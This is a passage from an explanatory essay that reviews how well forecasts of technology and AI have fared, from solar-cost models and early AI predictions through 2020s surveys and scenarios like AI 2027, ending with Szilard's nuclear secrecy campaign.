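To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at various dates in the past and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies including transistors, plastics and beer. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because years of fast progress tend to follow one another, as do slow ones. After they corrected the formula for this, it predicted the size of the errors well for almost every number of years ahead. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This gives Muehlhauser's impression some support, though few of the technologies had enough data for such long forecasts.

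Their main example is solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. Applying the corrected formula to 33 years of data gives these forecasts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt:

| Year | Middle forecast | Range with a 95% chance of containing the price |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

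Farmer and Lafond were confident that the price of solar modules would fall, but much less sure how far. They put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. A typical forecast error would put the 2030 price at the level the trend predicted for about 2020 or about 2040. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, so the price reached the middle forecast for 2030 at least six years early.

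The same calculation for transistors gives a typical error of only about three years at that distance. Their cost fell much faster, by about 40% a year, and the shocks were small compared with the trend. This may be one reason old forecasts about computers did better than those in other fields.

The method has two limits. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because the data did not show a clear fall in cost. They report that their results do not depend much on which technologies they include, but a forecaster in 1956 could not have known that solar power would belong on the list and nuclear power would not. The method also needs years of cost data. Adding more information does not necessarily help. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on how much of a product factories had made, and found that they usually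 erred in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by a similar amount.

### Dartmouth, Simon and Dreyfus

AI researchers had no comparable measure of their distance from human-level AI. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from those that need new insights. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Insights are hard to date, and the three illustrate this by asking how anyone would predict when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years when they wrote.

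The founders of AI research expected fast progress. In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer trying to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They forecast "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, which is less than human-level AI but much more than a summer's work could deliver.

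Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast at the time. The four men were leading experts, they divided the problem into sensible parts, and computers already did calculations that had required skilled people. Nobody had discovered that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, can be much harder for a machine than arithmetic. But one of the main computers then had about nine kilobytes of memory, so the plan assumed that intelligence needs very little of what a brain contains.

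Herbert Simon, another pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. People usually date it to his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon said people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as those that involve dealing with others face to face. He therefore distinguished what machines could do from how employers would use them, which many later forecasters failed to do, but he was still decades too early about the machines' abilities.

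In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and causing an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He noticed that AI projects tended to begin with an impressive success, which led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He argued that people understand language and recognise objects by using context and unconscious processes, and that the programs of the time had nothing similar. Dreyfus had no background in AI, but Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient". Muehlhauser also thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right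 reasons, but admits that he can't know whether Dreyfus would have persuaded him in 1965.

Dreyfus had given good reasons to think that existing methods would stall, but his wording sometimes suggested that no computer could ever do better, which those reasons did not show. Shannon was more careful, saying in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. The neural networks behind today's AI loosely fit that description, but Shannon did not say when such a machine would arrive.

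The famous forecasts also make the early field look more optimistic than it was. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. A government would have received much better advice from the whole group than from Simon alone.

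### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single year and found little agreement, with experts often differing by fifty years. They also rejected the popular suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

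Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), the column used for the comparison recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, so Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, adding that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

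Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | Placed AI 10–25 years ahead | Placed AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though some are very small. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years remains, but is much stronger among people who had chosen to work on general AI or to write about the future.

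The collection has other weaknesses. After AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and doubtful entries, its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contained 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, which the collection recorded as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. A comparison with surveys suggests that such effects shift public predictions earlier by less than a decade.

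The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is also weak evidence that recent predictions were bad. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that predictions that have already failed must have had short horizons. For example, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it placed AI less than about 22 years ahead.

It can sometimes be reasonable to keep predicting that AI is twenty years away. If AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait would be twenty years however long people had already waited. But this defence works only if researchers learn nothing from their progress or lack of it. The joke that AI is always twenty years away is therefore a fair criticism of anyone who claims to track progress closely but never changes the number of years remaining.

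### When change comes sooner than experts expect

People developing a technology can also predict that it will arrive later than it does. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

Shannon thought in 1963 that forecasts of technology were more often too cautious than too bold, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. If a machine's speed rose from 50 to 100 in two years, a straight line would put it at 350 ten years later, whereas doubling every two years would put it at 3,200. He added that forecasters cannot foresee sudden changes of direction, so they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as fanciful.

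Past embarrassment can also make experts cautious. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers learned from the failures of the 1960s to guard against optimism, and the collection contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992. According to Planned Obsolescence, the speed at which language models improved in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists errors in both directions. AI could write simple sorting programs five years before the forecast date of 2026, but it still could not fold laundry as well as people by the date forecast for that task.

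Shifting every date later to correct for optimism can make a forecast worse. AI Impacts (2015) argued that researchers working on general AI underestimated the time remaining, probably by decades, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. In public predictions made since 2000, these researchers' median date was 2033, against 2051 for other AI researchers. Ord's current median of 2038 and Kokotajlo's of 2030 are both closer to 2033 than to 2051, although the definitions differ.

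Armstrong and Sotala recommended greatly increasing the uncertainty around any predicted date for AI, which is safer than moving the date. A wider range includes more early dates as well as more late ones, so the record of missed dates is a poor argument for waiting.

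## How recent forecasts of AI have fared

Since 2016, forecasters have published many predictions about AI with dates and often probabilities, which earlier futurists seldom gave. Enough of those dates have passed to show how well professional forecasters, AI researchers, enthusiasts and a well-known sceptic predicted developments a few years ahead.

### A tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

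The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

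By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four things AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
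| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' predictions were further off. On the Olympiad question alone, their Brier score would be about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. But the four results are not independent. Improvements in the same kind of language model produced all of them, so anyone who failed to foresee those improvements would have done badly on all four.

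The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both baselines. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

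The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about human extinction deserve more trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risks. The superforecasters' failure on the Olympiad is therefore little reason to prefer the experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe. The next set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

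AI systems now rival good human forecasters on short-range questions. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that ten professionals and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and received 738 responses (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). A third survey, in late 2023, reached 2,778 researchers from six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares all three surveys.

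Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which each had a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined forecasts.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
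| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the two columns should be close together, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. How the question was asked also mattered within the first column. In 2023, researchers who named the year when the chance would reach 50% chose one 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a single year from these surveys deserves little confidence.

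The researchers also forecast when AI would reach narrower milestones, and some of those dates have passed. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked 32 of the milestones in February 2023. The 2016 forecasts implied that about nine would have been reached by then, and he judged that ten had. Progress was faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and playing games.

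He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers' timing as a group was not far off in either direction over the first six and a half years. But ten of the 32 milestones were met, and giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Nobody knew that rate in 2016, but the comparison suggests that the researchers had limited ability to tell which milestones would come first. His method also rounded many of their probabilities down, which may have hidden some skill.

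The good overall result may also have been partly luck. One reader found in the 2022 survey's data that researchers had placed several milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. At least one had already happened when the researchers answered.

Forecasts about mathematics have since been wrong by a much larger margin. In this table, "by 2033" means the researchers gave at least even odds that the event would happen within ten years.

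| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | by 2033 | had not happened by early 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | by 2033 | happened in about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | by 2033 | happened by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2060 | 2045 | AI proved several major theorems in 2026 |
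| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | not asked | 2050 | happened in 2026 |

The last question gave as examples the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that Armstrong and colleagues had used in 2014 as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

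The 2023 question required an AI to work without further human input, so a strict grading depends on how much people steered each system. The invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, is a fairly clear case. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December 2026 that an internal model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers had then confirmed it. The survey's date was therefore about 24 years too late.

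The researchers also got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, ten years before an AI solved one of the great open problems, but AI solved such a problem first, and people still wire houses. Their answers were also inconsistent, because they expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, three years before they expected machines to solve such a problem.

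Researchers often changed their forecasts only after seeing a breakthrough. The date by which they expected AI to outperform people at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts about writing had changed in a similar way. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a bestseller by 2049, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2019, after an advance in language models, the date was 2034. Such surveys show what informed people believe at the time, but they would have given governments little warning of what happened in mathematics.

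### Scenarios of fast progress

A few people expected much faster progress and described it in detail. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story in which he correctly predicted that companies would build ever larger language models and people would talk to AI assistants every day. He expected AI to reach an expert level in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game that requires players to negotiate, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Like Asimov, he was less accurate about society than about technology. He imagined that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which has not happened to that extent.

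In *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. His argument relied on growth in computing power and better algorithms each contributing about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a threefold gain, for a combined tenfold gain every year.

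In mid-2026 an independent grader assessed eight of the essay's predictions. The grader judged three to be on track: the tenfold trend, the enormous growth in investment, and models outperforming college graduates at office work. Two were still open, including the one about AI researchers, and two were too early to grade. The grader marked one wrong. The essay had predicted that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms, but Chinese developers now release such models some months behind the best American ones.

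A reader replied that the leading companies still have a real advantage, and the grader conceded that the verdict was closer than "wrong" suggests. The grader also disclosed that Claude, an AI model, had helped substantially with the research and drafting.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is easier to check because it contains many numbers. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all its programming early in 2027 and leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In February 2026 the group behind it marked its own work. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. These are some of the comparisons:

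| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| When the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

To get the pace, the group divided the progress made by the progress predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the score rose 2.5 points from 72% instead of the predicted 13, so progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted. The group then averaged the results for different categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given a higher figure, 75%, and their median 84%. The group preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered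 a less direct sign of what AI can do.

The result of even a careful self-assessment can depend heavily on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the forecasters' own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the graph published in April 2025, which contained an error.

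The group judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. It admitted that one passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when it published the scenario. The group had an obvious conflict of interest in grading its own work, but its headline figure of 65% is not flattering.

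At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid advance that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Events later in 2026 made the scenario look more accurate in some respects. A volunteer unconnected to the group tracks 53 of its predictions, and in spring 2026 counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. Most of the others were only beginning to show or could not yet be tested. The volunteer also noticed that dangers were arriving before the general abilities expected to produce them. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, about a year before an AI with similar skills appears in the scenario.

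Anthropic's valuation also nearly caught up with the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic went public in November, and share prices reported by the Associated Press and *Fortune* imply that it was worth about $2.2 trillion on 4 December.

The scenario still looks too fast on programming. On one path consistent with it, AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. The best public models often finish tasks that would take such a person a day or more. The leading companies hold back stronger models, so the gap may be smaller than it appears. Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025, but in early 2026 he brought his median for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

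### Anthropic's official forecast

Anthropic made an even more aggressive prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood took the description to imply that AI could do virtually all AI research without people, and would call the prediction false if AI obviously could not do so by the start of July 2027.

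That date is seven months away. AI has arguably already met the description in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, but people still direct that research.

Redwood also set out what should happen in the meantime if Anthropic's forecast was right. AI would make the company's research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and would do virtually all their work by December. Such intermediate predictions are useful because they let people change their plans before the final date.

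Forecasts need a good measure of progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood thought this had not come true, and also that the share of code written by AI was the wrong measure. AI was probably writing most of the code added to projects by Anthropic's employees, yet they reported working only 20–40% faster.

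Redwood based its doubts mainly on METR's trend. Extended to the end of 2026, the trend implied that AI models would succeed half the time at tasks that take people about 16 hours, or two working days. That is broadly in line with what the best public models can do now. As in the 2022 tournament, it was hard to forecast more accurately than by extending the trend.

### A survey with a one-year horizon

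Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. In a survey that the website AI Digest opened at the end of 2024, 421 people made forecasts for 2025. The research institute Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants had found the survey through AI Digest. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome. They were far more alarmed than the researchers in the earlier surveys, whose median date was 2047.

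| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
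| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly perfect. Among the tests, the largest errors were on Cybench and OSWorld, where AI did better than expected. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate overall. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on computing power and transformative AI that Luu had criticised, finished third.

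The participants were much less accurate about the effects of AI outside the laboratory than about test scores. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure in the survey was several months old. But even with an updated figure of $6.4 billion, the growth of two to three times a year that many assumed would have given at most $19 billion, which was still too low. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make a biological or similar weapon, and OpenAI did raise it. However, they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

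### A sceptic's record

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company sold millions of home cleaning robots, thought the public was expecting far too much. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

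In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that his 2018 predictions held up pretty well but were slightly too optimistic overall. In mid-2026, he graded all the remaining predictions with dates before 2030, several of them early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%. He expected no robot before 2028 that could help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and he has still not seen a reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks. When his forecasts here were wrong, they were mostly too optimistic. For example, he thought space companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one company is building new vehicles and the other has paused its flights.

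Brooks was right to think that machines would spread slowly, but his "no earlier than" format made success easier, because such a prediction is correct if the event doesn't happen before the given date. A distant date, such as 2100, makes the prediction safer still. Brooks chose much closer dates, which makes his successes more informative, but they still resemble Caplan's careful bets against big changes.

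Brooks also grades himself, and some of his verdicts are disputable. He predicted that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. Waymo's cars appear to do this now, but Brooks does not count them because staff can send the cars instructions remotely. He had stated in 2019 that remote operation would not count as driverless, so he did not invent the condition afterwards. Still, the 2032 date would have been a poor guide for a city deciding how to regulate these cars or help taxi drivers.

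Brooks's record on language models is weaker. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He now says that language models fulfilled this prediction, while admitting that he had no idea what the next big thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, so their success is better evidence that deep learning still had room to improve. He also predicted in 2018 that by 2020 the popular press would be saying that the era of deep learning was over. Brooks (2020) called the achievements of machine learning "rather pathetic" next to human performance and worried about what would happen when the bubble burst.

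### Too slow in 2022, too fast in 2025

The 2022 forecasts and *AI 2027* were wrong in opposite directions, partly because they relied on different kinds of evidence. Expecting little to change over three years is sensible for most questions about the world, and it worked for many of the tournament's questions, but it fails when a technology is improving quickly. The participants also could not have known that ChatGPT would attract so much money to the field, or that companies would train models to reason at length before answering. One such model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%.

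By 2025 AI was clearly progressing fast, and the risk for forecasters was assuming that this progress would soon speed itself up. *AI 2027* relies on AI speeding up AI research, so an error in estimating the current speed-up grows over time. Its authors now think they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. In a randomised trial METR ran around then, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. *AI 2027* also predicted a quick rise in SWE-bench Verified scores, but models that already solved most of the problems improved slowly on the rest.

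The survey's error was also much larger than that of *AI 2027*. At 65% of the predicted pace, something that *AI 2027* placed two years ahead would take about three. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a great mathematical problem to take 27 years to solve, and it took three. Someone preparing for AI's effect on mathematics would have been far better off relying on *AI 2027* than on the survey.

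Some forecasts of rapid progress have still been wrong. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotic taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. Even Brooks was too optimistic about almost every machine that has to move through the world. The forecasts that proved too slow were mainly about what software could do and how much companies would earn from it. The boldest claim in *AI 2027*, that automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year, has not yet been tested.

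## What early warnings achieved for nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

Even an accurate forecast is of little use unless somebody can act on it in time. Three well-known warnings suggest what acting early can achieve. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear explosives in 1933, and the United States went on to build the bomb. Biologists paused some of their own DNA experiments in 1974, and the microbes they feared never appeared. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 about machines that could copy themselves, which nobody has yet built.

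### Szilard's idea of 1933

In 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei contain enormous energy but not how to release it. Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany for London, realised that if one neutron could make a nucleus release two, each of those could set off another nucleus, and the reactions would multiply. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, says Szilard saw the military danger quickly partly because he had read H. G. Wells, whose 1914 novel *The World Set Free* described atomic bombs.

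Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and in 1936 the British Admiralty agreed to keep it secret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) puts the lead time from the patent to the first bomb at about 11 years. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other.

Leading British physicists were unimpressed, with good reason. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and explains that his patent assumed a nuclear reaction that nobody knew to exist. Szilard was not thinking of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which German chemists discovered only in December 1938.

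Szilard's early start gave him little advantage in knowledge. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week. But Szilard had been thinking about the consequences for five years, so he began asking colleagues to keep quiet almost immediately.

### What secrecy achieved

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign from letters and interviews. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" He thought caution meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi eventually agreed to delay publication, and several British and American physicists promised to help.

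Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join Szilard's plan to withhold fission results. Szilard had written that he might send a cable, but none came for weeks, and the group had meanwhile read a mistaken press report that Americans had already published the main result. Weart thinks the group might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had proposed it. In April 1939 the group published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

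Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld a paper of his own and persuaded others to do the same. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit got journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and his committee stopped the publication of sensitive work. The American government took no part in this. Weart and Ord describe what the physicists withheld and what scientists elsewhere knew:

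| Result withheld in 1940 | What scientists elsewhere knew |
|---|---|
| Szilard's calculation that a nuclear reactor could probably work | French, German and Soviet physicists had reached similar conclusions |
| Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite | Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement that year, but the Germans apparently missed it |
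| Louis Turner's idea, in May, that a reactor could produce a new bomb material, later called plutonium | German scientists worked it out in July, and British ones by early 1941 |

The carbon result is the most likely to have mattered. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and judged it unsuitable. The German programme then depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

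*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much less likely. It recalculates how readily the wartime graphite samples captured neutrons. The German graphite came to 7.7 millibarns and the American graphite made for the first working reactor to 4.1, while pure carbon would have come to 3.2. A German colleague of Bothe's had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

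The Americans had found an exceptionally pure petroleum product in Pennsylvania to make graphite from. Germany had nothing similar, and it needed its coke, the raw material for graphite, to make steel. Another German physicist realised in 1941 that impurities explained part of Bothe's result, but an army review the following year concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Germans would probably have learned from Fermi's figure only that graphite purer than they could make would work.

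MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average but may not have made much difference, because Germany was far behind for other reasons. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker argues that German officials and scientists did not expect a bomb to be ready in time for the war, so they never attempted a project on the American scale.

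The secrecy cost little money, although a graduate student had to hold back his doctoral thesis. It also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. Wellerstein considers the system of secrecy Szilard's most important legacy. Its founders expected it to be temporary, but it became the secrecy that still surrounds nuclear weapons.

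### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Wellerstein doubts that the letter had much effect on when the bomb arrived. Roosevelt set up a small committee to coordinate research, and Wellerstein thinks another part of the government would soon have done the same. The turning point came in 1941, when a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American committee filed the British report away, and a physicist from the British programme had to cross the Atlantic to persuade the Americans to act. Ord gives Szilard more credit for getting the government involved, but by his figures that involvement was limited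 at first. The United States spent $15 million in the three years after the letter and about $1.8 billion in the next three.

Szilard's letter may not have been decisive, but the British programme also began with a warning. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two German-speaking émigré physicists, calculated that a bomb might need only "a pound or two" of a rare form of uranium. They urged Britain to build one because Germany might do so. Fear of a German bomb therefore helped start both the American and British programmes, although Germany never came close to having one. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing." The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

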